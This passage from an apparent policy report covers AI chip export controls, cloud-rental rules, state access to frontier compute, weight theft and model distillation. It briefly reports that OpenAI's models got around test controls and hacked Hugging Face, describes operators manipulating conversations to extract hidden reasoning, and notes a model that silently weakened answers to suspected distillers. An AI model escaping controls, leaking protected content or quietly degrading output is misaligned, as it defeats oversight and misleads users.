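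China could probably spare enough chips for a Russian frontier model if Beijing decided that one was worth having. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 production to equal 880,000 H100s. 1% of that would match the Indian shipments, and 4% would give Russia enough peak arithmetic for a 90-day frontier run. But scarcity makes a large sale doubtful, because ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all want the same chips and are bigger and easier customers. Russian engineers would also face the same immature software that caused DeepSeek's attempt to train on Ascends to fail.

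US penalties threaten some Chinese companies more than others. Alibaba and ByteDance use American chips and have business abroad to protect. Huawei is already on the Entity List and has much less to lose, although the banks that handle its payments may still be wary of Sber. Releasing open weights avoids this risk, because the developer has no contract with the Russian user and receives no payment. This probably explains why Chinese models have spread much faster in Russia than Chinese chips.

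### Iran

Iran has capable engineers but very little known AI hardware. Its Simorgh supercomputer, which opened in 2021, reportedly ran at 0.56 petaflops, about the combined 64-bit speed of nine H100s. The country must have more GPUs than that in universities, companies and the military, but there is no credible public count. Russia imported thousands of modern chips, and nothing suggests that Iran has that many.

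Iranian developers have mostly adapted small foreign models. The University of Tehran made PersianMind by training Meta's Llama 2 further on Persian text, and the company Part AI made Dorna the same way from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In March 2025 Iran's vice president for science presented a prototype of a national AI platform, developed with Sharif University of Technology, that was supposed to work without the global internet. That would be useful because the government often shuts the internet down, but it is little evidence of how good the models are.

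Iran has signed broad agreements with China and Russia, a 25-year cooperation agreement with China in 2021 and a strategic partnership treaty with Russia in January 2025. Neither is evidence that Iran has received AI chips. Russia can't easily spare any, and Chinese companies would have even less commercial reason to supply Iran than to supply Russia's Sber.

The US embargo on Iran covers most trade and financial services, not just chips. Many Iranian banks lost access to the SWIFT payment network in 2018, and leading American AI companies don't offer their services in Iran. Since June 2025 the United States has also barred most Iranians from entering the country, which makes it harder for researchers to study or attend conferences there. Iranians can avoid most of these obstacles by using open-weight models such as Qwen, which they can download without a visa or a bank account.

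Domestic politics may limit what Iran does with foreign help. Kiselev describes how sanctions helped create a boom in local technology companies in the 2010s, including Iranian versions of Amazon and Uber, until members of the elite seized the businesses. The risk of seizure would discourage founders from building a commercial AI laboratory. It matters less for a military or intelligence agency that wants to adapt an existing model, which a small team could do with a few servers and a state budget.

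Iranian hackers were already using foreign models when the models were much weaker. Microsoft and OpenAI reported in February 2024 that a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards had used language models to write phishing messages and help with code. The companies did not find that the models had enabled any major new kind of attack. That finding predates the open models of late 2026, so it doesn't show what such a group could do with them.

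### North Korea

North Korea is the most isolated of the three, but its hackers steal enough money to pay for a frontier cluster. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. At the $43,000 per chip that Indosat paid in Jakarta, that would buy about 35,000 Blackwells, more than twice the number needed for a 90-day frontier run. But the thieves lose some of the money while laundering it, and the government also has weapons programs to fund.

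Buying and running the chips would be much harder. North Korea would need to get hundreds of racks across the border, probably through China, then power and repair them without Nvidia's help. The smuggling cases show that intermediaries can move that many chips into China, but they don't show that anyone has sent even a hundred on to North Korea. The country also has few people who have trained a large model, and most of its researchers have little internet access.

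In a January 2024 report for the website 38 North, Hyuk Kim described North Korean research on machine learning, including a war game simulation that used reinforcement learning. He also found papers that North Koreans had written with scholars in China and elsewhere. A 2016 UN resolution requires governments to suspend most scientific cooperation with people North Korea sponsors, apart from medical exchanges. North Korean researchers can learn useful methods from joint papers, but these were academic projects far smaller than a frontier training run.

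In their 2024 partnership treaty, Russia and North Korea promised to encourage joint research in fields including AI. Russia has good reason to reward North Korea for sending troops to fight Ukraine and may share expertise or drone technology, but it has few AI chips to offer. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, so outsiders are now less likely to find out what the two countries exchange.

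Workers abroad give North Korea a more direct route to foreign models. The UN panel reported that it had about 3,000 IT workers in other countries and 1,000 at home, who earned an estimated $250–600 million a year. Another UN resolution had required countries to send North Korean workers home by December 2019. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean operatives had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American companies. Some operatives appeared unable to write code or communicate professionally in English without it.

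These workers needed only access to a model that someone else ran, not a cluster or a partner government. The provider could close their accounts once it noticed them. They could avoid this by switching to an open-weight model on a server they controlled, but they would have to find the chips to run it.

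## Does restricting rented computing power close the gap?

Restricting rented computing power narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Since November 19, 2026, data centers outside the United States have generally needed a US license to supply large amounts of computing power to companies from embargoed states. The requirement covers leases as large as INF Tech's and Tencent's, but not smaller leases, chips in American data centers, or the recommendation systems of online retailers and social media companies. China also owns enough chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so losing the rented ones would mainly slow its laboratories' move to larger models.

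### What the rule requires

BIS issued an interim final rule that took effect immediately but is open to public comment until January 19, 2027. The rule requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if a party to the deal knows the chips will go into a data center that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to a "significant volume of computing power", defined as more than 12 million TPP. As under the headquarters rule, a subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China.

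US export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when someone deliberately avoids the facts. A data center operator therefore can't protect itself by not asking who owns a customer. The rule also covers indirect access, so leasing through a middleman doesn't remove the duty.

An operator may need a US export license long after its chips arrive. Suppose a Thai company buys 5,000 B200s for Thai customers and later leases half of them to a company from Shanghai. The chips don't move, but US export law treats a change in their end use within a foreign country as an in-country transfer, so the Thai company needs a license before the lease begins. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase.

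| Situation | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| New chips for a foreign data center that will exceed the limit | A license before the sale |
| Installed chips that switch to serving embargoed companies above the limit | A license before the switch |
| A data center that was already above the limit when the rule came out | A license by February 17, 2027, or the operator may "face future export restrictions" |
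| Computing for a commercial recommender system | No license under the remote access control |
| Any advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | A license, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller files the required reports |

The license requirement for the five named countries doesn't depend on the 12 million TPP limit. A Malaysian company needs a license for even a small order of advanced chips, even if all its customers are Malaysian. BIS can therefore examine most new projects there before the chips arrive, instead of discovering a Chinese customer later. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Morrison Foerster says the rule also restores license requirements for Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which include Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia.

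The exception for American firms seems to apply only to the country requirement. Oracle could use it to send chips to Johor, but would apparently still need a license to give ByteDance more than 12 million TPP there.

The effect of restricting rented computing power could depend on what ByteDance does with the chips it rents. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees, because it thinks they don't pose the same security threat. ByteDance and Alibaba run some of the world's largest recommender systems and also develop leading language models. Chips rented to rank videos can also train a language model, and cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run. If BIS lets providers rely on what customers say, a large share of Chinese rentals could escape the restrictions. If it requires stricter checks, providers would have to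 examine their customers' work much more closely.

### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,840. The limit is therefore equivalent to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}840} \approx 758 \text{ H100s}.$$

A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so only 333 of them reach the limit. At 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s running for a whole year could perform

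$$758 \times (9.9 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4 \times (3.15 \times 10^{7}) \approx 9.5 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, or a little under 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years, or about five if the developer trained with 8-bit numbers and kept the chips as busy. No laboratory could stay near the frontier that way.

A company could still train a model like DeepSeek-V3 without exceeding the limit. DeepSeek disclosed that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would take 758 H100s about 3,700 hours, or five months. Fine-tuning takes far fewer chip-hours, and 758 H100s have enough memory for 21 copies of Kimi K3.

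Known offshore leases are well above the limit:

| Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwells in Jakarta | 83 million | 7 |
| 32,000 H100s, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | 507 million | 42 |
| Tencent's 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider | 540 million | 45 |

BIS set the same limit for every state in D:5, but its effect differs greatly between them. A lease of 758 H100s would add less than 0.03% to the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates China has or can use. It would add about 7% to Russia's documented total, and could be one of the most powerful AI systems available in Iran. Financial sanctions, more than the November rule, keep Russian and Iranian companies from signing such leases.

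A fixed limit also allows more capable models as training methods improve. If developers learn to train an equally good model with half the computation, 758 H100s will do what 1,516 did before. BIS would have to lower the limit from time to time to keep the same effect on capability.

### Does the limit apply to each customer or each site?

BIS hasn't clearly explained whether to count the computing power supplied to all customers from D:5 countries or Macau together or to count each customer separately. The rule's summary refers to data centers that supply significant computing power to "companies" from these places, which suggests a combined total, but its background section refers to access for "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each customer.

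Law firms describe the limit differently. Morrison Foerster writes that it applies when customers' access exceeds 12 million TPP at one data center or across linked ones, using the plural "customers". Wiley Rein (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, describes it as computing power supplied to "an entity".

If 20 unrelated Chinese companies each leased 700 H100s at the same site, they would have 14,000 chips between them. The operator would need no license if BIS counted each customer separately, but would be 18 times over the limit if BIS counted the whole site. A cautious operator would follow the stricter reading until BIS settles the question, because guessing wrong could lose it access to future chips.

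The provision on linked data centers keeps an operator from avoiding the limit by splitting one large cluster among several buildings. Data centers count as linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Large cloud companies usually connect their sites this way, so they may have to count all their embargoed customers across a region or worldwide. A small operator whose sites are not linked could have a full allowance at each one. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate computing for D:5 and Macau customers from the rest, and expects the counting method to be a major subject of public comments.

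### Can BIS regulate a service?

BIS gets its powers over chips mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers the export, reexport and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology. Renting out computing time moves none of these. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein.

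The November rule is meant to avoid the problem by controlling the chip's end use. BIS has long restricted otherwise lawful exports when the goods will go into missiles or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 it warned that exporting chips to a foreign cloud provider could require a license if the provider would use them to train models for an embargoed company's work on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The new rule applies the same approach to ordinary commercial customers. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule materially narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it.

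This reasoning works best for new chips, because BIS can attach conditions to a shipment it already controls. It is more doubtful for changes of use. An operator that replaces a Thai customer with a Chinese one could argue that it still sells cloud computing and that only its customer has changed. BIS would answer that its end-use controls often depend on who benefits from an item.

Leases that predate the rule are even harder to restrict, because the operator is only continuing an existing service. That may be why BIS threatened these operators with restrictions on future exports instead of plainly calling continued service a violation. Operators can also cite BIS's May 2026 guidance, which allowed bona fide data centers to keep using chips they already had.

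The courts may never resolve the dispute. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency, so an operator would have to find a less direct argument. It would also be suing the agency that licenses its future chip shipments. Most operators that depend on Nvidia will probably comply or apply for a license even if they doubt BIS's reading of the law.

### The Remote Access Security Act

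Congress could remove much of the doubt by enacting the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate the use of controlled items over a network. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says this would cover access by foreign persons through the internet or cloud services. The bill's effect would depend on how BIS used this power.

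An earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The new Senate version is S. 3519 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment reported that the bill had support from both parties, but that industry groups and foreign governments opposed it because they were wary of giving the United States sweeping authority over an international service. The bill had not become law by then, and the design of the November rule suggests that it still had not when the rule was written, since BIS would have had little reason to rely on chip transfers if it could already regulate access directly.

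Opponents of the November rule can cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacks the power it now claims. But the bill would cover much more than the rule does, which weakens this argument. The bill's biggest practical addition could be coverage of data centers inside the United States.

The November control requires a license only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. Selling chips to a data center operator in Texas is none of these, even though BIS describes the control as applying to data centers "wherever located". The operator can then lease those chips to a company from Beijing without a license under the November control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the bill is meant to bring some foreign access to US-hosted computing within BIS's authority.

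Where American chips are located matters very little if the aim is to stop Chinese developers from training frontier models on them, so it's strange for a US rule to treat a data center in Malaysia more strictly than one in Texas. There is a case for the difference, because US authorities can investigate the Texas operator and collect information from it much more easily.

### How much could China lose?

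ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies have or can use about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, including about 1.03 million that they rent abroad. Losing all the rented computing power would cut the total by 37%, to about 1.8 million. That is still more than 50 times the 32,000 H100s needed to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 90 days, though many of the remaining chips are old, scattered or busy with other work.

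The actual loss will probably be smaller. Suppose that a quarter of the rented chips are in the United States, serve recommender systems or belong to leases under the limit, and that BIS licenses a third of the rest. China would then lose

$$1.03 \text{ million} \times 0.75 \times 0.67 \approx 515{,}000 \text{ H100e},$$

or about 18% of its total. Both shares are only illustrations, because neither BIS nor the cloud companies have published the information needed to estimate them.

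The rule could have a bigger effect on growth, because Chinese companies were counting on new data centers in Southeast Asia to help them keep up with American laboratories. A Chinese laboratory that can't add Blackwells in Johor will have to compete for Huawei chips, buy H200s under license, or turn to smugglers. So the rule may matter much more for the models of 2028 than for those of early 2027.

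### Hidden owners and divided workloads

A Chinese company could rent computing power through a front company that appears to be Singaporean. The dispute over Megaspeed's ownership shows that it can be hard to check who is behind a company, and controls on chip sales have had the same problem for years.

Cloud operators are better placed than chip sellers to detect evasion, because a large lease involves months of payments, technical support and network traffic, whereas a seller may never see the chips again after the sale. If a supposed Singaporean start-up sends all its training data from Beijing, the operator could notice and can cut off access the same day. But an operator has less reason to look if Chinese customers provide most of its income.

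A developer might also divide its work among many providers, keeping each lease below the limit. A single 10²⁶ run in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s in one place, equivalent to 42 leases of 758 chips. Because distributed training wastes some computing power, the developer would actually need about 100 leases, based on Epoch AI's estimate of how efficiency falls with the number of sites. BIS might also argue that the sites had become linked, but the definition seems to have been written for facilities that one operator networks together, and it's unclear whether a connection made by the customer would count.

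Managing 100 contracts for one training run would be slow and conspicuous. But small experiments don't have to exchange results, so they lose nothing by running in different places. OpenAI used most of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and other work outside its final training runs. If Chinese laboratories have similar needs, they could keep renting a useful amount of computing power in small pieces and save their own large clusters for the final runs.

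### Who will enforce the rule?

In 2025 CNAS reported that BIS had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data center projects. Even with several more officers, BIS couldn't regularly inspect all these projects, and an inspection would show only that the chips were there. To find out who was using the chips, an officer would need contracts, ownership records and usage logs.

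BIS's press release says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (BIS). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The White House's involvement might bring political support, but BIS's staff now have to interpret and enforce a complicated rule that others drafted.

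Foreign operators will need help to follow restrictions on rented computing power. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that fines have been rising while government training and outreach have slowed. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) describes a Commerce Department that emphasizes enforcement and engages less with industry. Higher fines make large companies more careful, but they do little to help a medium-sized Thai operator work out whether its customer's parent company is Chinese. BIS has answered common questions and published instructions for the reports that American firms must file, though it warns that the instructions may change.

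The strongest reason to expect compliance is that operators want more chips. The United States doesn't have to catch every violation if a company believes that one discovered lease could end its supply of Nvidia hardware. The threat of losing that supply should work well on a growing company, but it will work less well on one that has already bought all the chips it wants, or on a shell company that its owners can replace. BIS has also threatened import restrictions, stricter chip licensing and a lower status in the US export control system for governments that tolerate evasion.

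### Will BIS grant the licenses?

BIS will review applications to rent advanced chips case by case, while a company from a D:5 (arms-embargoed) country that wants to own them abroad still faces a presumption of denial. A Chinese developer might therefore be allowed to rent chips in Malaysia that it wouldn't be allowed to buy there. The rule doesn't specify how many licenses BIS will grant, so it could amount to anything from a near-ban to a moderately inconvenient approval process.

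Supporters can defend this flexibility because it would let BIS approve a lease for a shopping app and refuse one for a military contractor, or require the operator to report how the customer uses the chips. BIS could also approve existing leases for a limited period to give operators time to find other customers.

But flexibility makes the rule easier to trade away. The administration has already agreed to let China buy H200s in return for a 25% fee, and the reported cap for one Chinese customer is 75,000 chips. That many H200s would total about 1.2 billion TPP, 99 times the amount at which a foreign data center needs a license. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that these sales increase China's ability to develop better frontier models. If BIS approved many of these sales, strict limits on rentals would mostly change where Chinese companies used American chips.

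### What the United States could give up

Some opponents of cloud controls argue that renting is safer for the United States than the alternatives. The customer never owns the chip, the operator can end the lease, and US agencies may learn something about what the customer is doing. If a Chinese laboratory moves to smuggled Nvidia chips or Huawei's Ascends, US agencies have a harder time monitoring it, and cloud operators can't cut off its access to those chips.

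The argument that leases give Washington leverage is strongest for American cloud companies, because US agencies have much less access to an Indonesian operator. That leverage has little value if Washington never uses it, since a developer that has downloaded its model's weights still has the model when the lease ends. A licensing system could preserve some of the benefits by allowing leases with operators that report to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but it would work only if BIS approved enough leases to keep Chinese customers interested.

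China could also retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if the United States "insist[s] on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction". These statements came days before a meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026).

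The Commerce Ministry's statement didn't mention rare earths, the metals manufacturers need for powerful magnets and many electronic parts. They are still the most obvious threat, because China dominates their processing and has used them as leverage before. In October 2025, it announced broad new export controls on rare earths shortly after BIS extended its blacklist to companies owned by listed firms. Within weeks, the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. This suggests that Beijing could force changes to the November rule, at least if it were willing to accept another trade conflict. In early December, BIS's website still presented the rule as current.

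Countries in Southeast Asia might respond by buying Chinese chips. Many governments there want data centers for their own economies and resent needing Washington's permission to build them. But Huawei makes far too few Ascend chips to replace Nvidia's, and Chinese companies already want more than it can supply. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has also warned foreign users about the legal risk of using Ascend chips.

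Malaysia's experience shows how awkward the choice between Nvidia and Huawei chips is. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. For the next year or two, a data center that can't get Nvidia chips is more likely to stay empty or look for American customers than to install Ascends. The risk that it will turn to Ascends will grow if Huawei solves its memory shortage.

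### Checking customers

Know-your-customer checks, like those banks use against money laundering, could make the rule easier to enforce. A cloud provider would verify who was signing the contract, trace the customer's owners, ask what the customer planned to do and watch for behavior that didn't match. The provider could apply the November limit without reading the customer's code or data, because it already knows how many chips it has assigned to each account.

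In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a broader scheme that would have required American cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities and report when one trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The department hadn't adopted the proposal when President Biden left office a year later. Such reporting would help with workloads divided among providers, since each provider sees only its own leases but a government office could add them up. It would work best if Japan, Malaysia and other host countries collected the same information.

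The United States already relies on customer checks for H200 sales to China. The applicant must describe to BIS how the Chinese recipient screens its customers, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. A Chinese data center is thus expected to turn away its own country's military, and US officials have few ways to check whether it does. Customer checks are more credible where the operator has something to lose and an outside authority can audit it.

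Wise expects restrictions on rented computing power to require cloud companies to verify customers more closely and document individual transactions. Amazon or Microsoft can spread the cost over millions of customers, but a small provider may refuse anyone with a Chinese name or address. That would hurt many lawful customers, including people who left China years ago. Checking only very large leases would avoid most of this harm, because few customers need hundreds of the newest chips.

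### Checking where chips are

Location checks address smuggling, which becomes more attractive when renting becomes harder. In the simplest design, a trusted server sends a random message to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so the time the reply takes sets a limit on the chip's distance from the server:

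$$\text{distance} \leq \frac{200{,}000 \text{ km/s} \times \text{round-trip time}}{2}.$$

If a chip replied to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, that would show it was no more than 500 kilometers away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

Such a check might have exposed the alleged Supermicro scheme, because non-working replicas can't sign messages. The check depends on the signing key staying secret and on the owner keeping the chip connected. A chip that stops responding could be in Shanghai or broken, so someone would still have to investigate.

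In 2025, Nvidia developed optional software for locating its chips, and the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location checks on export-controlled chips. China has objected to the idea, and its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over concerns that H20 chips might contain tracking or shutdown features. Nvidia denied that they did. Mandatory checks could lead some lawful buyers to prefer chips from other countries, though few comparable chips are available.

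Location checks would not stop an ordinary lease. The chips INF Tech rented were in Jakarta, where Indosat had said they would be, so they would have passed every location check. Regulators would need customer checks to find out who was renting the chips and location checks to make sure they stayed there.

### Early effects

The clearest effects so far are on financing for new data centers in Malaysia. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that bankers said they had stopped about half of all financing deals for upcoming projects. The report appeared on November 13, three days before BIS released the rule, so lenders were reacting to the smuggling investigations and to the controls they expected.

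Mustaffa (2026) reports in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* that by November 25, investors and lenders were reassessing projects that depended on demand from Chinese AI companies. Malaysia had attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of the year. Analysts cited in CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) warned that closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the industry's growth. Construction delays could leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power to rent in 2028, though they won't reduce the chips available to those laboratories this winter.

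Host governments have mostly avoided direct confrontation. Singapore said it didn't condone companies that used their association with the country to get around other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with US authorities (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Malaysiakini reports that Malaysia began investigating alleged re-exports of chips while asking Washington to clarify the rule.

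No public evidence yet shows that a major Chinese developer has lost a cluster or moved a training run because of the rule. Operators with existing leases have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If BIS approves most of their applications, or if operators miss the deadline and keep receiving new chips, Chinese companies will have little reason to change their plans.

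## Does restricting access to trained models close the gap?

Restricting access to trained models makes copying slower and more expensive, but it can't close the gap while Chinese developers publish models only a few months behind the best closed ones. The US government also restricts very little. It removed its only general control on model weights in November 2026, so it is now up to the companies that own the models to keep embargoed users out.

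There are three separate things to restrict:

| Target | Who restricts it in December 2026 | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Possession of closed weights | The laboratories, through their own security | Theft |
| Use of a closed model over the internet | The laboratories, through bans and account checks | False accounts and resellers |
| Publication of open weights | Nobody in the US government | Everything, since anyone can download the files |

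### The short life of the weights control

BIS created the control, classified as 4E091, in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send a closed model's weights to another country if training the model had taken 10²⁶ or more operations. Fine-tuning counted toward the total, but collecting and preparing data did not. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub, a license exception covered the United States and 18 allied countries. Almost everyone else faced a presumption of denial.

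The control also applied to weights trained abroad on chips covered by US export law. If Tencent had trained a closed model of that size on the B200s it rents from a Japanese provider, it would have needed a US license to bring the weights to China. If BIS had enforced the control, it would have made offshore training much less useful to Chinese companies.

But Tencent could have avoided the requirement by publishing the weights, because 4E091 excluded open-weight models. BIS excluded them mainly because no open-weight model was then known to have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and because it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now". Developers could also train a published model further and keep the result private. The rule allowed at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations for this, about six times as many as DeepSeek-V3's entire training used.

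A second exclusion would have weakened the control over time. BIS did not want to restrict closed models that were worse than those anyone could download, so it exempted any model trained with less computation than would be needed to match the best downloadable one. Each strong release from Moonshot or DeepSeek could therefore have removed the license requirement for some American closed models.

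The threshold is also out of date. BIS used training compute as a proxy for ability and expected the dangerous models to be those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, were trained with less compute than that, so 4E091 would not have covered them.

BIS added a "red flag" warning for cloud providers. If a provider helped train a covered model for a customer based or owned outside the United States and the 18 partner countries, it was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. Otherwise it risked aiding a violation. BIS wrote the warning mainly for data centers in the United States that served American subsidiaries of foreign companies. The remote access rule of November 2026 does not cover those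 data centers, so the red flag would have applied to some training runs that no current rule covers.

None of this took practical effect, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations, however. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), from Congress's auditor, GAO, found that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress. BIS deleted 4E091 in November 2026.

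Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* notes that the conditions on H200 sales to China still limit transfers of weights that remote users train on those chips. But the conditions don't protect the weights of American models.

### What would it take to stop theft?

License requirements don't stop theft, so protecting closed weights depends mostly on the laboratories' security. That security has to meet an unusually high standard because someone who steals one copy of a model can make as many more as they like, while a smuggler has only the chips that get past customs. BIS cited this ease of copying in 2025 as a reason to presume denial for nearly every export of weights.

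Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), identified 38 ways to steal a laboratory's model weights, including bribing staff and tampering with hardware. They set out five levels of security, the highest of which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. They thought laboratories couldn't reach that level without government help. Laboratories have since improved their security, but they also run their models in many more places.

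One promising defense uses the size of the files. Suppose a closed model is as large as Kimi K3, with 2.8 terabytes of weights, and its lead over the best free download lasts about 90 days. To make a theft over the network take that long, the laboratory would have to limit unexplained outgoing traffic to

$$\frac{2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 8 \text{ bits}}{7.8 \times 10^{6} \text{ s}} \approx 2.9 \text{ megabits a second},$$

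about as much as a video call uses. A laboratory can't cap its total traffic that tightly, because it sends answers to millions of people. It could give each server that holds weights a small allowance and route everything else through machines that don't hold them. A thief could still compress the weights or carry out a drive, so the laboratory would need physical security as well.

A laboratory also has to guard against the software it runs itself. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) says that OpenAI's models got around the controls on a test in July 2026 and hacked the company Hugging Face. Nobody has reported that the models took weights, but an AI agent with access to a research cluster could potentially steal them, as a human insider could.

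### Who may use a closed model?

US export law has generally not restricted the use of hosted models. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS has long held that letting foreigners use software on a US server isn't an export, provided they can't download the software or obtain its code. The AI Diffusion Rule followed the same approach and put no new limits on APIs, which let other companies' programs use a model.

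The laboratories' own bans go much further. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other unsupported countries in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported places such as China. This extension works much like the headquarters rule for chips. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that it would cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

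Labs also check identities. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked organizations for a government ID before they can use some of its advanced models through the API, and each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days. Such checks make it harder to open thousands of accounts, but they don't help when a real customer resells access or when a company forwards its own users' requests to Claude, as Moonshot has allegedly done.

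A laboratory can also delay a model's general release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which had unusually strong hacking skills, only to selected organizations that would use it to secure their software. In June it put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with added safeguards. The limited release kept this class of model away from most would-be distillers for about two months. A longer delay would have extended this protection but lost Anthropic a lot of sales.

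### How well do the defenses work?

The bans alone have worked poorly. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged under 700 exchanges each, a number a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic counted far more exchanges later that year.

OpenAI has had similar trouble. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes an operation to extract the internal reasoning that the company hides from users. The operators manipulated conversations so that the model would reveal the protected text, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI traced the first activity to early July, so the operators may have had weeks or months before it stopped them. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI linked some of the operators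 to Moonshot but gave no hard evidence.

The number of bans grew over the year, and detection may have improved. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) summarizes a November statement in which OpenAI said it bans thousands of linked accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands. The company removes whole networks rather than single accounts, and it has used six AI models to attack its own defenses in tests. Its stated goal is to leave distillers with less data, higher costs and slower progress, which is more modest than stopping them.

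The number of bans doesn't measure how much data distillers collected before the bans. If OpenAI banned 20,000 accounts in a week and each had already made 700 exchanges, the distillers would have collected 14 million exchanges. A better measure would be how many exchanges a distiller completes before losing an account, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic regularly publishes that.

There is better evidence that hiding a model's reasoning helps. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model, one on the full reasoning of a teacher model about as capable as GPT-6 Astra and the other on only the summaries and final answers that users see. The first copy generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, according to 新智元. However, the result covers only one field, and OpenAI has an interest in it because it hides its models' reasoning from users. The second copy was still learning from the teacher's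 visible answers, which OpenAI can't hide from paying customers.

Anthropic has closed off one way of extracting Claude's reasoning. Customers who build software on Claude could previously edit earlier parts of a conversation around a recorded block of reasoning, which Anthropic calls a common technique for large-scale distillation. Anthropic stopped new accounts from doing this on several models, and all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, adds that Anthropic has strengthened the separation between its older and newer models. It is too early to tell how much these changes have reduced distillation.

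### What lawful users pay

Editing past conversations also has ordinary uses, as Anthropic acknowledges, and developers who relied on it have had to adapt their software.

An earlier measure caused more anger. Claude Fable 5 originally had safeguards that changed its responses to suspected distillation without telling the user, so a researcher could have mistaken a weakened answer for the model's best work. In June 2026 Anthropic apologized, saying it had "made the wrong trade-off", and began to show users when it passed a flagged request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 (WinBuzzer (2026)).

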